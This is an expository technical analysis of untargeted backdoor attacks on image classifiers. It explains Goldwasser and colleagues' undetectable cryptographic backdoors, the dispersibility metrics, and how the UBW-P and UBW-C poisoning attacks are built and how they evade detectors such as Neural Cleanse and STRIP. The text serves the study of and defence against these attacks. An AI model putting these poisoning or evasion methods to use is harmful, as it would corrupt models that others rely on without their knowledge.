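Scattered errors have their clearest advantage when someone monitors a classifier's outputs without knowing the right answers. Suppose a service classifies 10,000 images a day, drawn at random from ten equally common classes, and 200 of them carry a trigger, 20 from each class. If the classifier is otherwise perfect, the expected daily totals are:

| Backdoor | Predictions in target class | Predictions in each other class | Wrong answers |
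|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Single-target | 1,180 | 980 | 180 |
| Untargeted, even spread | no target; 1,000 in every class | 1,000 | 200 |

The single target gains 180 predictions, because the 20 triggered images that belong to it are still assigned to it. By chance, a class total varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 30$, so the gain is six standard deviations. With an even spread, each class loses 20 images and gains 20, and the day-to-day variation stays the same, so no analysis of class totals could reveal the attack. The next-class rule would also leave the totals unchanged, so an attacker who only wants to defeat this check does not need scattered errors.

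Detection is easier in this example than it would be in practice. Real traffic changes with the weather, the season and the customers, so a class may easily gain 180 images without an attack. A patient attacker can also send fewer images. At 40 a day, the single target class gains only 36, little more than one standard deviation.

Spreading the errors removes the cheaper warning, but a check against true labels still reveals almost the same harm from both backdoors. Suppose the classifier normally makes 1,000 mistakes a day, spread evenly over the classes, again with a standard deviation of 30. The single-target backdoor adds 160 and the scattered one 180, both more than five standard deviations. Labelling all 10,000 images a day is expensive, so staff might label a random 500 each day instead. The scattered errors then add about nine mistakes to the usual 50, which is well within chance.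 After 30 days they add 270 to the usual 1,500, which is more than seven standard deviations.

Wang, Yao and colleagues considered a related check, which looks for a skew towards the target class in a network's mistakes on ordinary images, but rejected it because it consistently failed on their infected traffic-sign network. That network's backdoor had a single target, so even a targeted attack may not leave a visible skew on images without the trigger.

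### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these defences exploit traces that particular attacks leave behind. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, investigated whether an attacker could provably leave none. In their definition, honest training produces a classifier $h$ with two possible outputs, −1 and 1. The attacker produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key, which turns any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ such that

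$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish $\tilde h$ from $h$ appreciably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem size.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a checker to the classifier that treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and overrides the normal output if the signature is valid. In their example of a loan classifier, the attacker could trigger the override by changing only a few low-order bits of the requested amount.

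This method works with any training procedure, provided that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Someone without the key cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. But this guarantee covers only people who can submit inputs and see outputs, so someone who reads the model's code may notice the checker.

The second construction withstands full inspection of the weights and training data, but only for a much simpler kind of network. It has one hidden layer of cosine functions with random weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$, and only the output weights $w_i$ are trained:

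$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret direction. Adding the key to the input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the sum and the predicted class. Distinguishing these numbers from numbers drawn without the secret direction would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The attacker can use the client's specified data and algorithm unchanged and tamper only with the random number generator. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, under a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

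Neither result shows that a poisoned dataset can plant an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary deep image classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning is detectable, citing the spectral test. With their cosine backdoor, anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract the two and recover the key.

The guarantees do not depend on the attack being untargeted. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks produce the same output, and the errors within a true class have zero entropy. Cryptography hides the backdoor without any dispersibility. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) presents a newer construction of this kind, whose proof also rests on a computational hardness assumption.

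A defender may be able to disable a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, the trigger has little effect, whichever wrong class it would otherwise cause. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger can be, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate on clean inputs.

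### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work distinguishes more explicitly between kinds of stealth. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested 17 defences against 12 attacks designed to hide in the images or activations. The attacks still left conspicuous neurons in the network, which defences that examined the weights could exploit. In response, the researchers designed Grond, an attack that limits changes to the weights during training.

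Many detectors still look for a particular poisoned class. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) needs no images, but after deciding whether a model has a backdoor, it tries to identify the poisoned class, which an evenly scattered backdoor does not have. Similarly, *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) notes that an attacker who trains a backdoor into every class might defeat earlier detectors that compare scores across classes.

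*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports that all-to-all attacks leave anomalies in the final-layer weights of every class. When the researchers had nothing to base their detector's settings on, they compared whole models instead, measuring how similar the models' detection scores were and looking for models that differed from the rest. This could in principle work for scattered errors too, if they make a model's scores unusual, but it requires a collection of mostly clean models.

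Detectors may also depend on the trigger working for every true class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) found that attacks on one or several source classes were consistently harder to detect than attacks on all classes at similar poisoning rates. All these attacks had a fixed target, so the result is about which images a trigger affects, not how widely the errors are spread across classes.

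Some defences try to remove the backdoor without looking for a target class. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) did this for networks that communicate in brief pulses, without assuming any number of targets. It reduced the success rate of an all-to-all attack from 63.9% to 16.0%, although the attack was weak to begin with. Karayalçin and colleagues removed a single direction from the weights of 33 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. They computed the direction as the average difference between the activations of triggered and clean images, which requires knowing the trigger but does not require a target class. However, they tested only targeted attacks.

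Disabling the known trigger may not remove the backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that after some defences reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, other patterns could still activate the same backdoor more than 90% of the time. They too studied backdoors with a fixed target.

Other repair methods rely on patterns that scattered errors could reverse. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, observed that when a backdoored network classifies a triggered image of a dog as "truck", its second choice is usually "dog". The true class was among the top two for more than 80% of triggered images, so they train a second network on the first one's probabilities with the assigned label left out. With random wrong labels, the true class is the only one that a triggered image never gets in training, so a network that learned this perfectly would rank "dog" last.

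The most explicit move away from target classes is in object detection, where a backdoor may also make objects vanish or appear. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that an earlier detector, ODSCAN, fails when an attack has no fixed pairing of true and target classes. Its own method looks for shifts in the distribution of the raw predictions, before the system discards overlapping boxes. *ODPure* (2026) aims to neutralise triggers using only the current image and the model's outputs, without assuming knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

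## Dispersibility defined in 2022

In *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, Li and colleagues set the three goals for a hidden mark that a dataset's owner adds to the data. They describe effectiveness and stealthiness in a clause each, but define dispersibility with a formula.

Dispersibility became the third goal because earlier dataset watermarks used targeted backdoors, which let anyone who learned the trigger force a model trained on the data to output the target class. Scattering the errors across classes would take away that control. Dispersibility therefore measures how uncertain the wrong prediction remains for someone who knows the true class of a triggered image.

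### Counting predictions within each class

The calculation starts with $N$ triggered images and the classes that a network predicts for them. For each true class $j$, let $N_j$ be the number of images of that class, and let $P^{(j)}_i$ be the share of them that the network assigns to class $i$. These shares have an entropy $H(P^{(j)})$. The prediction dispersibility is the average of these entropies, weighted by the number of images in each class:

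$$D_p = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{N_j}{N}\, H\big(P^{(j)}\big)$$

Here is a small example with three classes and 40 triggered images:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted truck | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (10 images) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.693 |
| Dog (10 images) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.325 |
| Truck (20 images) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$$D_p = \frac{10 \times 0.693 + 10 \times 0.325 + 20 \times 0}{40} = 0.255$$

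All 40 predictions are wrong, so the attack succeeds completely, but its errors are fairly predictable. $D_p$ is the conditional entropy of the predicted class given the true class. With two wrong classes available for each image, an even split between them would have given a $D_p$ of 0.693. Pooling all 40 predictions (29 cat, 5 dog and 6 truck) would give an entropy of 0.778, but would not show that every truck is classified as a cat.

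The formula treats correct and incorrect predictions alike. Suppose a ten-class network with no backdoor correctly classifies 92% of the trigger-free images in each class and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes. Its $D_p$ on those images is 0.455. $D_p$ therefore means little without the attack's success rate.

A single value of $D_p$ also doesn't determine how predictable the errors are. A $D_p$ of 1.099 ($\ln 3$) could come from a network that splits the triggered images of each class evenly among three wrong classes, so that the best guess is right a third of the time. It could also come from a ten-class network that sends 74.5% of each class to one wrong class and scatters the rest evenly over the other eight. Someone who knew the main wrong class for each true class could predict that network's answer for about three images in four. Li and colleagues write that a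 larger $D_p$ makes it harder to manipulate predictions deterministically. This is generally true, but the share of each class's triggered images that go to the most common wrong class would measure it more directly.

Small test sets also lower $D_p$. Li and colleagues used an ImageNet subset with 50 classes and 50 test images per class. If a perfect untargeted backdoor assigned every image to one of the 49 wrong classes at random, some classes would get several images and others none. The entropy would average about 3.34, below the maximum of $\ln 49 = 3.89$. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, the shortfall is only about 0.004. Values from the two datasets are therefore hard to compare, even after each is divided by its theoretical maximum.

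Wu and Zhang kept the three goals in 2025 but replaced $D_p$ with a score of their own.

### Why gradients cannot increase it directly

An attacker who wants a high $D_p$ might try to increase it by gradient ascent, adjusting either the network's weights or the pixels of the poisoned training images. This requires a slope, the rate at which $D_p$ changes when a weight or pixel value changes slightly.

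Suppose a network gives a triggered cat image a 40% probability of being a ship and 38% of being a frog, so the image counts as a ship. If a small adjustment changes the probabilities to 39.5% and 38.5%, the image still counts as a ship and $D_p$ does not change. $D_p$ jumps when "frog" overtakes "ship" and the image moves to another class. The slope of $D_p$ is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps.

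Li and colleagues call $D_p$ non-differentiable for this reason. The flat stretches are arguably the bigger obstacle, because they give the optimiser no direction to move in. Accuracy has the same problem, which is why ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss instead of the number of mistakes.

Raising the cross-entropy loss on the true label would provide a gradient for training, but it would not necessarily spread the errors across classes. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.01% on every triggered cat. The loss is 9.2 whether the remaining 99.99% always goes to "ship" or to a different wrong class for each cat. As Li and colleagues point out, a targeted attack can also maximise this loss if its target differs from the true class. An attacker who wants the errors spread across classes therefore has to include that goal in the objective.

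### Two measures that use probabilities

Li and colleagues define two substitutes that use the network's full list of probabilities $f(x)$ for each image, so that small changes count. Sample-wise dispersibility is the average uncertainty of the individual outputs:

$$D_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(f(x_i)\big)$$

This is the entropy that STRIP averages over its blended images, apart from the base of the logarithm.

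Class-wise dispersibility first averages the outputs within each true class and then takes the entropy:

$$D_c = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{N_j}{N}\,H\big(\bar f_j\big), \qquad \bar f_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j} f(x_i)$$

An example with two triggered images of cats shows the difference. The network gives the first image 99% for "ship" and 1% for "frog", and the second 1% for "ship" and 99% for "frog". Each output has an entropy of 0.056, so $D_s = 0.056$. The average output is 50% for each class, so $D_c = 0.693$. $D_p$ is also 0.693, since the network classifies one image as a ship and the other as a frog.

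$D_c$ is therefore similar to $D_p$, but uses fractional votes instead of whole ones. The two are equal if the network is completely certain about every image.

### The inequality between them, and its two printed versions

For any set of images, $D_c$ is at least as large as $D_s$. The reason is that entropy is concave. Each term of it has the form $-t \ln t$, a curve that bends downward everywhere because its second derivative is $-1/t$. For such a function, Jensen's inequality states that the value at an average is at least the average of the values. Applied to the images of class $j$, this gives

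$$H\big(\bar f_j\big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j} H\big(f(x_i)\big)$$

Multiplying both sides by $N_j/N$ and adding up the classes turns the left side into $D_c$ and the right side into $D_s$.

The gap also has a meaning of its own. Writing $f_k(x_i)$ for the probability of class $k$ and $\bar f_{y_i,k}$ for its average over images with the same true class,

$$D_c - D_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i)\,\ln\frac{f_k(x_i)}{\bar f_{y_i,k}}$$

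This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between an image's output and the average output of its class. For the two cats it is 0.637. So $D_c$ includes both the uncertainty about each image and the disagreement between images of the same class, while $D_s$ includes only the uncertainty.

The conference paper and its supplement both print the inequality correctly, as $D_s \le D_c$, but the proof in the supplement has a slip. Li and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality within a class, then write the entropy of a single image where the average entropy over the class's images should be. Restoring the average repairs the proof. As written, the line falsely implies that no image's output can have a higher entropy than the average output of its class. For example, if a network assigns probability 1 to "dog" for nine triggered cat images and equal probabilities to all ten classes for a tenth,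 the tenth output has an entropy of 2.303, while the average output has an entropy of 0.500.

Their condition for equality is also too strict. They require the network to give the same output for every image in the dataset, but it is enough for images of the same true class to share an output. For example, $D_s$ and $D_c$ are equal if the network gives every triggered cat 90% for "dog" and every triggered dog 60% for "truck", with the remaining probabilities also identical within each class.

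The preprint of the same paper contains a much weaker lemma, $D_c > D_s/N$. On 10,000 images with $D_s = 2$, it guarantees only that $D_c$ exceeds 0.0002. The strict inequality also fails when both measures are zero, as when a network assigns probability 1 to "airplane" for every triggered image. Softmax probabilities are never quite 0 or 1 in exact arithmetic, so a real network reaches this case only through rounding. But a lemma about classifiers in general should cover it, as the one in the conference version does.

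It is unclear why the lemma changed. In a comment on the preprint, Li and colleagues mention only that they fixed some typos in the previous version. They may have noticed the faulty line in the proof and weakened the claim, but the original inequality was correct.

### What raising D_s achieves

Li and colleagues use the lemma to justify maximising only $D_s$. By their Theorem 1, the highest $D_s$ achievable over all settings $\theta$ of the generator that adds the trigger cannot exceed the highest achievable $D_c$. They conclude that maximising $D_s$ optimises both measures at once.

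This conclusion is stronger than the theorem. $D_s$ is a lower bound on $D_c$, so raising $D_s$ forces $D_c$ up only once the two are equal. Suppose a network is certain about every triggered image and spreads its predictions evenly over ten classes, so that $D_s = 0$ and $D_c = 2.303$. If an optimiser changes the network so that every image gets 50% for "ship" and 50% for "frog", $D_s$ rises to 0.693 but $D_c$ falls to 0.693. The bound becomes useful when $D_s$ is near its maximum of 2.303. If $D_s$ reaches 2.2, $D_c$ must lie between 2.2 and 2.303.

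However, $D_s$ has a practical advantage because training uses small batches. Li and colleagues note that $D_c$ is hard to estimate from a batch when there are many classes. With 50 classes, their batches of 128 images average 2.6 images per class, too few for a reliable average output. If a batch contains only one image of each class, the class average is that image's output, and the estimate of $D_c$ equals $D_s$. A batch estimate of $D_s$ is an ordinary average over images and does not have this bias.

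Neither the lemma nor the theorem mentions $D_p$, the quantity that Li and colleagues set out to increase. They write that maximising the substitutes will have "similar effects", but, as noted earlier, uncertain outputs need not mean scattered predictions. The table shows four ways a ten-class network could treat a large set of triggered cats:

| Output for each triggered cat | $D_s$ | $D_c$ | $D_p$ |
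|---|---|---|---|
| 100% ship, for every cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.9% ship and 9.9% for each other class, for every cat | 2.302 | 2.302 | 0 |
| 100% for one class, with a tenth of the cats in each class | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 10.9% for one class and 9.9% for the rest, with each class leading for a tenth of the cats | 2.302 | 2.303 | 2.303 |

The slight lean towards "ship" scores almost perfectly on both substitutes but has a $D_p$ of zero. This failure is plausible because all the images carry the same trigger, so a small preference caused by the trigger would tip them all towards the same class. Maximising $D_s$ does little to remove such a preference, since removing it would raise the score by less than 0.001.

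Confident, evenly scattered predictions score zero on $D_s$, so an attacker who used it to choose between two trained networks could discard the better one. $D_c$ scores this case correctly, but it is as misleading as $D_s$ when predictions lean only slightly toward one class.

Maximising $D_s$ may still work. When outputs are nearly uniform, small differences between images determine which class comes first, and those differences may well vary from one cat image to another. Whether they do depends on the network and the images, so $D_p$ has to be measured afterwards.

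### How much spread a successful attack can have

As in the CIFAR-10 example, an even spread over all $K$ classes includes the true one, which limits the attack's success rate to $(K-1)/K$. An attack that succeeds every time can spread its predictions over only the other $K-1$ classes, which lowers the maximum of $D_p$ from $\ln K$ to $\ln(K-1)$.

The cost depends heavily on the number of classes:

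| Number of classes | Maximum $D_p$ | Maximum $D_p$ at 100% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.099 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 2.197 |
| 50 | 3.912 | 3.892 |

With two classes, a fully successful attack has no spread at all, whereas with 50 the conflict hardly matters.

A general formula covers every success rate. Suppose the network misclassifies a share $a$ of the triggered images in a class. One part of the entropy comes from whether the prediction is right or wrong. This is the entropy of two outcomes,

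$$h(a) = -a\ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a)$$

The other part comes from which wrong class the network chooses. It applies only to the share $a$ of the images, and it is largest when those images are spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong classes. Together they give

$$D_p \;\le\; h(a) + a\ln(K-1)$$

The limit still holds when classes have different success rates and $a$ is the overall rate, because the right side is a concave function of $a$.

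The same expression appears in Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) describes the inequality as a lower bound on the error in choosing between several hypotheses. The inequality usually limits how uncertain the truth can be after a guess with a known error rate. Here the true class is known and the network's answer is uncertain, but the argument is identical.

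For ten classes, the ceiling is:

| Success rate | Highest possible $D_p$ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1.792 |
| 80% | 2.258 |
| 90% | 2.303 |
| 95% | 2.286 |
| 99% | 2.231 |
| 100% | 2.197 |

Raising the success rate up to 90% increases the maximum possible spread, so the two goals do not conflict in that range. Above 90%, each additional success reduces that maximum. $D_p$ alone can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order, because an attack that fails on a tenth of the images can score 2.303, which is higher than the score of any attack that never fails.

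Li and colleagues recognise this tension but explain it through $D_s$. They argue that when $D_s$ is at its maximum, every output is uniform and the success rate is only $(K-1)/K$. On a test set with equally large classes, that figure is right no matter how the software breaks ties. If it picks a class at random, about a tenth of the picks are correct. If it always picks the first class in the list, it labels every CIFAR-10 image an airplane, which is correct for the tenth of the images that show airplanes. The tie-breaking rule does affect $D_p$, which is about 2.303 with random picks and zero if the software always picks the first class.

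They add that neither $D_p$ nor $D_s$ can reach its maximum at a success rate of 100%. This is true, but at that rate $D_s$ can come as close to its maximum as the attacker likes, while $D_p$ must stay at least 0.105 below its own. For example, the cats with 10.9% for "ship" are all misclassified, and their $D_s$ is within 0.001 of the maximum.

Maximizing $D_s$ conflicts with maximizing the loss on the true label. If a network assigns the true class probability $p_y$, its output entropy is at most $h(p_y) + (1-p_y)\ln(K-1)$, which is the same ceiling applied to a single image. At $p_y = 10\%$ in a ten-class problem, the loss and the highest possible entropy are both 2.303. Lowering $p_y$ to 0.1% triples the loss to 6.908 but reduces the highest possible entropy only to 2.203. An attacker can therefore raise the loss substantially and still keep most of the available entropy.

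The ceiling can also reveal inconsistencies in published figures. For the smallest trigger in one CIFAR-10 experiment, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 4.38% on all test images and a $D_p$ of 0.7065, but $D_p$ cannot exceed 0.276 at that success rate. They also report a success rate of 15% on the images that the network classifies correctly without the trigger, and that rate would allow a $D_p$ of up to 0.752. Either the 4.38% is a misprint, or the success rate and $D_p$ come from different sets of images.

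## Two ways to build an untargeted backdoor from training data alone

Li and colleagues designed two untargeted backdoor watermark (UBW) attacks that aim for a high $D_p$ by altering only the training data. UBW-P gives the poisoned training images random labels, while UBW-C leaves their labels correct.

### Random labels

In UBW-P, the attacker picks training images at random, adds a visible square to each and replaces its label with one drawn uniformly from all classes. The victim then trains a network on the data as usual. This is nearly the same as the random target attack from 2017, except that the new label can also be the correct one.

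If the attacker poisons 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 500 of them keep their correct label. If the network's predictions on triggered images were as random as the poisoned images' labels, the attack would succeed only 90% of the time.

UBW-P does little to hide the poisoned images, since each one carries a visible square and most have a wrong label. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the square with the slight warp used in WaNet, a targeted attack. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the success rate from 92.3% to 73.0% and $D_p$ from 2.25 to 2.04. The warp is hard to see, but most of the labels are still wrong, so a label filter like that of Turner and colleagues could find many of the images.

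### Correct labels and hidden changes

UBW-C has to teach a network to misclassify triggered images using training images that have correct labels and no visible trigger. It adapts a targeted attack by Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*. The attacker makes small changes $\theta$ to the poisoned training images and looks for the changes that maximise

$$\sum_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'; w^*),\, y\big) + \lambda\, H\big(f(x'; w^*)\big)\Big]$$

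where $x'$ is an image with the visible trigger, $y$ is its true class, and $w^*$ stands for the weights that result from training on the poisoned data. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ rewards wrong answers. The entropy $H$ rewards uncertain ones, as in $D_s$, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

This is a two-level optimisation, because every change to the images changes the outcome of training, and $w^*$ with it. Computing the exact effect would mean tracing the slope back through the entire training run. Gradient matching avoids this by considering only the direction of a training step. Let $u$ be the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the attacker's objective, and $v$ the direction in which training on the poisoned images actually moves them. The attacker adjusts the pixels to increase

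$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For a network with only two weights, suppose $u = (3, 4)$ and an unaltered cat image gives $v = (4, -3)$. The cosine is 0, so training on this image doesn't help the attacker. If small pixel changes turn $v$ into $(5, 2)$, the cosine rises to 0.85. The image still looks like a cat and is still labeled "cat", but training on it now moves the weights in roughly the direction the attacker wants.

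The paper's formula for UBW-C appears to have the wrong sign. Li and colleagues maximise the similarity between the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of their own objective. Training moves the weights against the first gradient, so it would lower the objective and make the network better at classifying triggered images. The same formula is correct in *Sleeper Agent*, where the attacker wants to lower the loss for the target class. UBW-C works in the experiments, so the code presumably has the correct sign.

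Two more techniques come from *Sleeper Agent*. The attacker poisons the images with the largest gradients, because these influence training most, and periodically retrains the network on the current poisoned data. Souri and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Gradient matching without either technique succeeded 34% of the time. Retraining alone raised this to 59%, image selection alone to 63%, and the two together to 85%.

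UBW-C also uses triggered images from only one source class when it matches gradients. According to Li and colleagues, the combined gradient of images from all classes may be too noisy to imitate.

UBW-C hides the poisoned images much better than UBW-P, but its trigger at test time is the same visible square. *Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reused the 2022 settings, limits the hidden changes to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Souri and colleagues used the same limit but note that people can sometimes detect images altered this much. Halving the limit reduced the success rate of their own attack from 85% to 37%. There is no similar test for UBW-C.

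Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *SoK*, a survey of ways to detect unauthorised use of datasets, that untargeted backdoors can be stealthier than targeted ones but are often less effective. In the training data, however, stealth depends on the labels and the changes to the images. UBW-P is as easy to see as an ordinary targeted attack that uses a square, and the targeted Sleeper Agent attack hides its images in the same way as UBW-C.

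### Results on two datasets

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet with 50 classes, 25,000 training images and 2,500 test images. They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. They poisoned 10% of the training data, except in the label-consistent attack on the ImageNet subset. That attack, by Turner and colleagues, can only poison images of its target class, which makes up 2% of the data. They set $\lambda$ to 2 for UBW-C.

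In the tables, ASR-A is the success rate on all triggered test images, and ASR-C is the rate on those that the network classifies correctly without the trigger. The last column is $D_p$ divided by its maximum, $\ln K$, so that the two datasets can be compared. All attacks except UBW-P and UBW-C are targeted. "Blended" uses a nearly transparent square as its trigger.

CIFAR-10 (10 classes):

| Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR-A (%) | ASR-C (%) | $D_p$ | Share of maximum |
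|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.53 | – | – | – | – |
| BadNets | 91.52 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Blended | 91.61 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| WaNet | 90.48 | 95.50 | 95.33 | 0.198 | 9% |
| UBW-P | 90.59 | 92.30 | 92.51 | 2.255 | 98% |
| Label-consistent | 82.94 | 96.00 | 95.80 | 0.928 | 40% |
| Sleeper Agent | 86.06 | 70.60 | 54.46 | 1.008 | 44% |
| UBW-C | 86.99 | 89.80 | 87.56 | 1.264 | 55% |

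ImageNet subset (50 classes):

| Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR-A (%) | ASR-C (%) | $D_p$ | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.30 | – | – | – | – |
| BadNets | 65.64 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Blended | 65.28 | 88.00 | 85.37 | 0.367 | 9% |
| WaNet | 62.56 | 78.00 | 73.17 | 0.712 | 18% |
| UBW-P | 62.60 | 82.00 | 82.61 | 2.716 | 69% |
| Label-consistent | 62.36 | 30.00 | 2.78 | 1.219 | 31% |
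| Sleeper Agent | 56.92 | 6.00 | 2.31 | 1.094 | 28% |
| UBW-C | 59.64 | 74.00 | 60.00 | 2.401 | 61% |

UBW-P spreads its predictions almost evenly across the classes on CIFAR-10, and its success rate of 92.3% is about what random labels should produce. On the subset, random answers would be wrong 98% of the time, but the attack succeeded on only 82% of images. The network had not fully learned the backdoor and still classified many of the triggered images correctly.

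The last column can make a spread look wider than it is, because entropy is logarithmic. An even split across $e^{D_p}$ classes would have the same entropy. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, that number is 3.5 for UBW-C and 9.5 for UBW-P. On the 50-class subset, it is 11 for UBW-C and 15 for UBW-P.

UBW-C is harder to see in the data, but it also lowers clean accuracy more, by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on the subset, compared with 1.9 and 4.7 for UBW-P. Someone who has only the poisoned dataset can't train a clean model for comparison, but if the dataset is well known, they can check their model's accuracy against published figures.

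The results for the subset probably come from 50 images of a single class. All seven ASR-A values are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 images, and the blended attack's $D_p$ of 0.3669 is the entropy of 44 images in one class and 6 in another. With 50 images, a success rate of 82% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69 to 90%. The small sample also limits $D_p$. Random wrong answers on 50 images would average 3.34, and UBW-P reaches 81% of that and UBW-C 72%.

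### Dispersion from failed attacks and ordinary mistakes

A targeted attack that partly fails can have a fairly high $D_p$. Sleeper Agent sent only 6% of the triggered images in the subset to its target class, yet its $D_p$ was 1.09. The other images were classified correctly or misclassified through ordinary errors, and both outcomes add to the entropy. A network with no backdoor, 60% accuracy and errors spread evenly over the 49 wrong classes would have a $D_p$ of 2.23, not far below UBW-C's 2.40. Real errors tend to cluster in similar-looking classes, so a real network's $D_p$ would be lower.

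Li and colleagues use this explanation for both targeted clean-label attacks, but it does not fit the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. If 96% of triggered images are classified as the target class, $D_p$ cannot exceed 0.256, but the table lists 0.928. Either the 96% and the 0.928 come from different images or one of them is wrong.

The same attack's clean accuracy is more likely low because the network is never trained on clean images of one class. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 within a single class means poisoning all 5,000 of that class's training images. Failing on the whole class would lower accuracy by a little over 9 points, and the actual drop was 9.6.

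Ordinary mistakes also inflate the success rate of an untargeted attack. On the subset, the network with UBW-C misclassifies about 40 of every 100 clean images. If those stay wrong when the trigger appears, and the trigger causes errors on 60% of the other 60, the total is 76 errors, close to the reported ASR-A of 74%. More than half of these errors would have happened without the backdoor. ASR-C is the better figure here because it leaves out images that the network misclassifies without the trigger.

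UBW-C's good results apply to one chosen source class, and the attack is much weaker as a backdoor for every class. When Li and colleagues matched gradients on images from all classes, ASR-A on the subset fell to 42.03%, barely above the network's 41.36% error rate on clean images, and ASR-C was 21.27%. On CIFAR-10, ASR-C fell from 87.56% to 50.31%.

ASR-C still includes mistakes that happen because the square covers part of the picture. To correct for this, Guo and colleagues subtracted the error rate of an untampered network on triggered images. This reduced UBW-C's result from 81% to 41% on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes, but only from 89% to 80% on CIFAR-10.

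The ASR-C values for UBW-C (60%) and Sleeper Agent (2.31%) on the subset are not directly comparable either, because predicting any wrong class counts as a success only for UBW-C.

### Poisoning rate, trigger size and entropy weight

Higher poisoning rates made both attacks more successful but lowered clean accuracy. Li and colleagues still call the success rates promising at 3%.

On CIFAR-10 they also varied the size of the square from 2 to 12. UBW-P was fairly insensitive to size, with an ASR-A between 82.6% and 88.3% and a $D_p$ between 2.23 and 2.28. UBW-C hardly worked at size 2, but its ASR-A was 71 to 78% at sizes 4 to 10 and 98% at size 12. Its $D_p$ varied between 1.10 and 1.79 for sizes 4 to 12 without a clear trend, and was lowest at size 12. With UBW-C, a larger trigger makes errors more likely but evidently does not spread them over more classes.

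Raising the entropy weight $\lambda$ increased UBW-C's $D_p$ and had little effect on its success rate. Li and colleagues conclude that $D_s$ is a good approximation of $D_p$. The two did move together in this experiment, which the theory could not guarantee. But even with $\lambda = 2$, the CIFAR-10 predictions were only as spread out as an even split over three or four classes.

### Tests against defences

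At test time, UBW-C adds the same square to every image, and this square is the trigger that Neural Cleanse, SentiNet and STRIP are designed to detect. Li and colleagues argue that UBW-C naturally escapes these defences because its trigger differs from image to image, but only the hidden changes in the training images vary. If UBW-C does escape them, the reason must be its effect on the predictions.

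The tests partly support this. Neural Cleanse reconstructed a pattern similar to the real trigger for BadNets, but only meaningless patterns for UBW-P and UBW-C. In STRIP, triggered images had an average entropy of 0.009 for BadNets, 1.54 for UBW-P and 1.20 for UBW-C. Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.28 for one CIFAR-10 network, so many of the untargeted images would probably pass as clean. But the threshold has to be set for each network from its clean images, and Li and colleagues do not report the clean images' entropy or a detection rate.

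Two defences that filter the training data gave less convincing results. The measure was the share of removed images that were poisoned. Since 10% of the data was poisoned, removing images at random would score about 10%.

| Way of choosing images to remove | Poisoned share, UBW-P | Poisoned share, UBW-C |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 10% | about 10% |
| Spectral signatures | 11.0% | 9.4% |
| Activation clustering | 52.6% | 20.5% |

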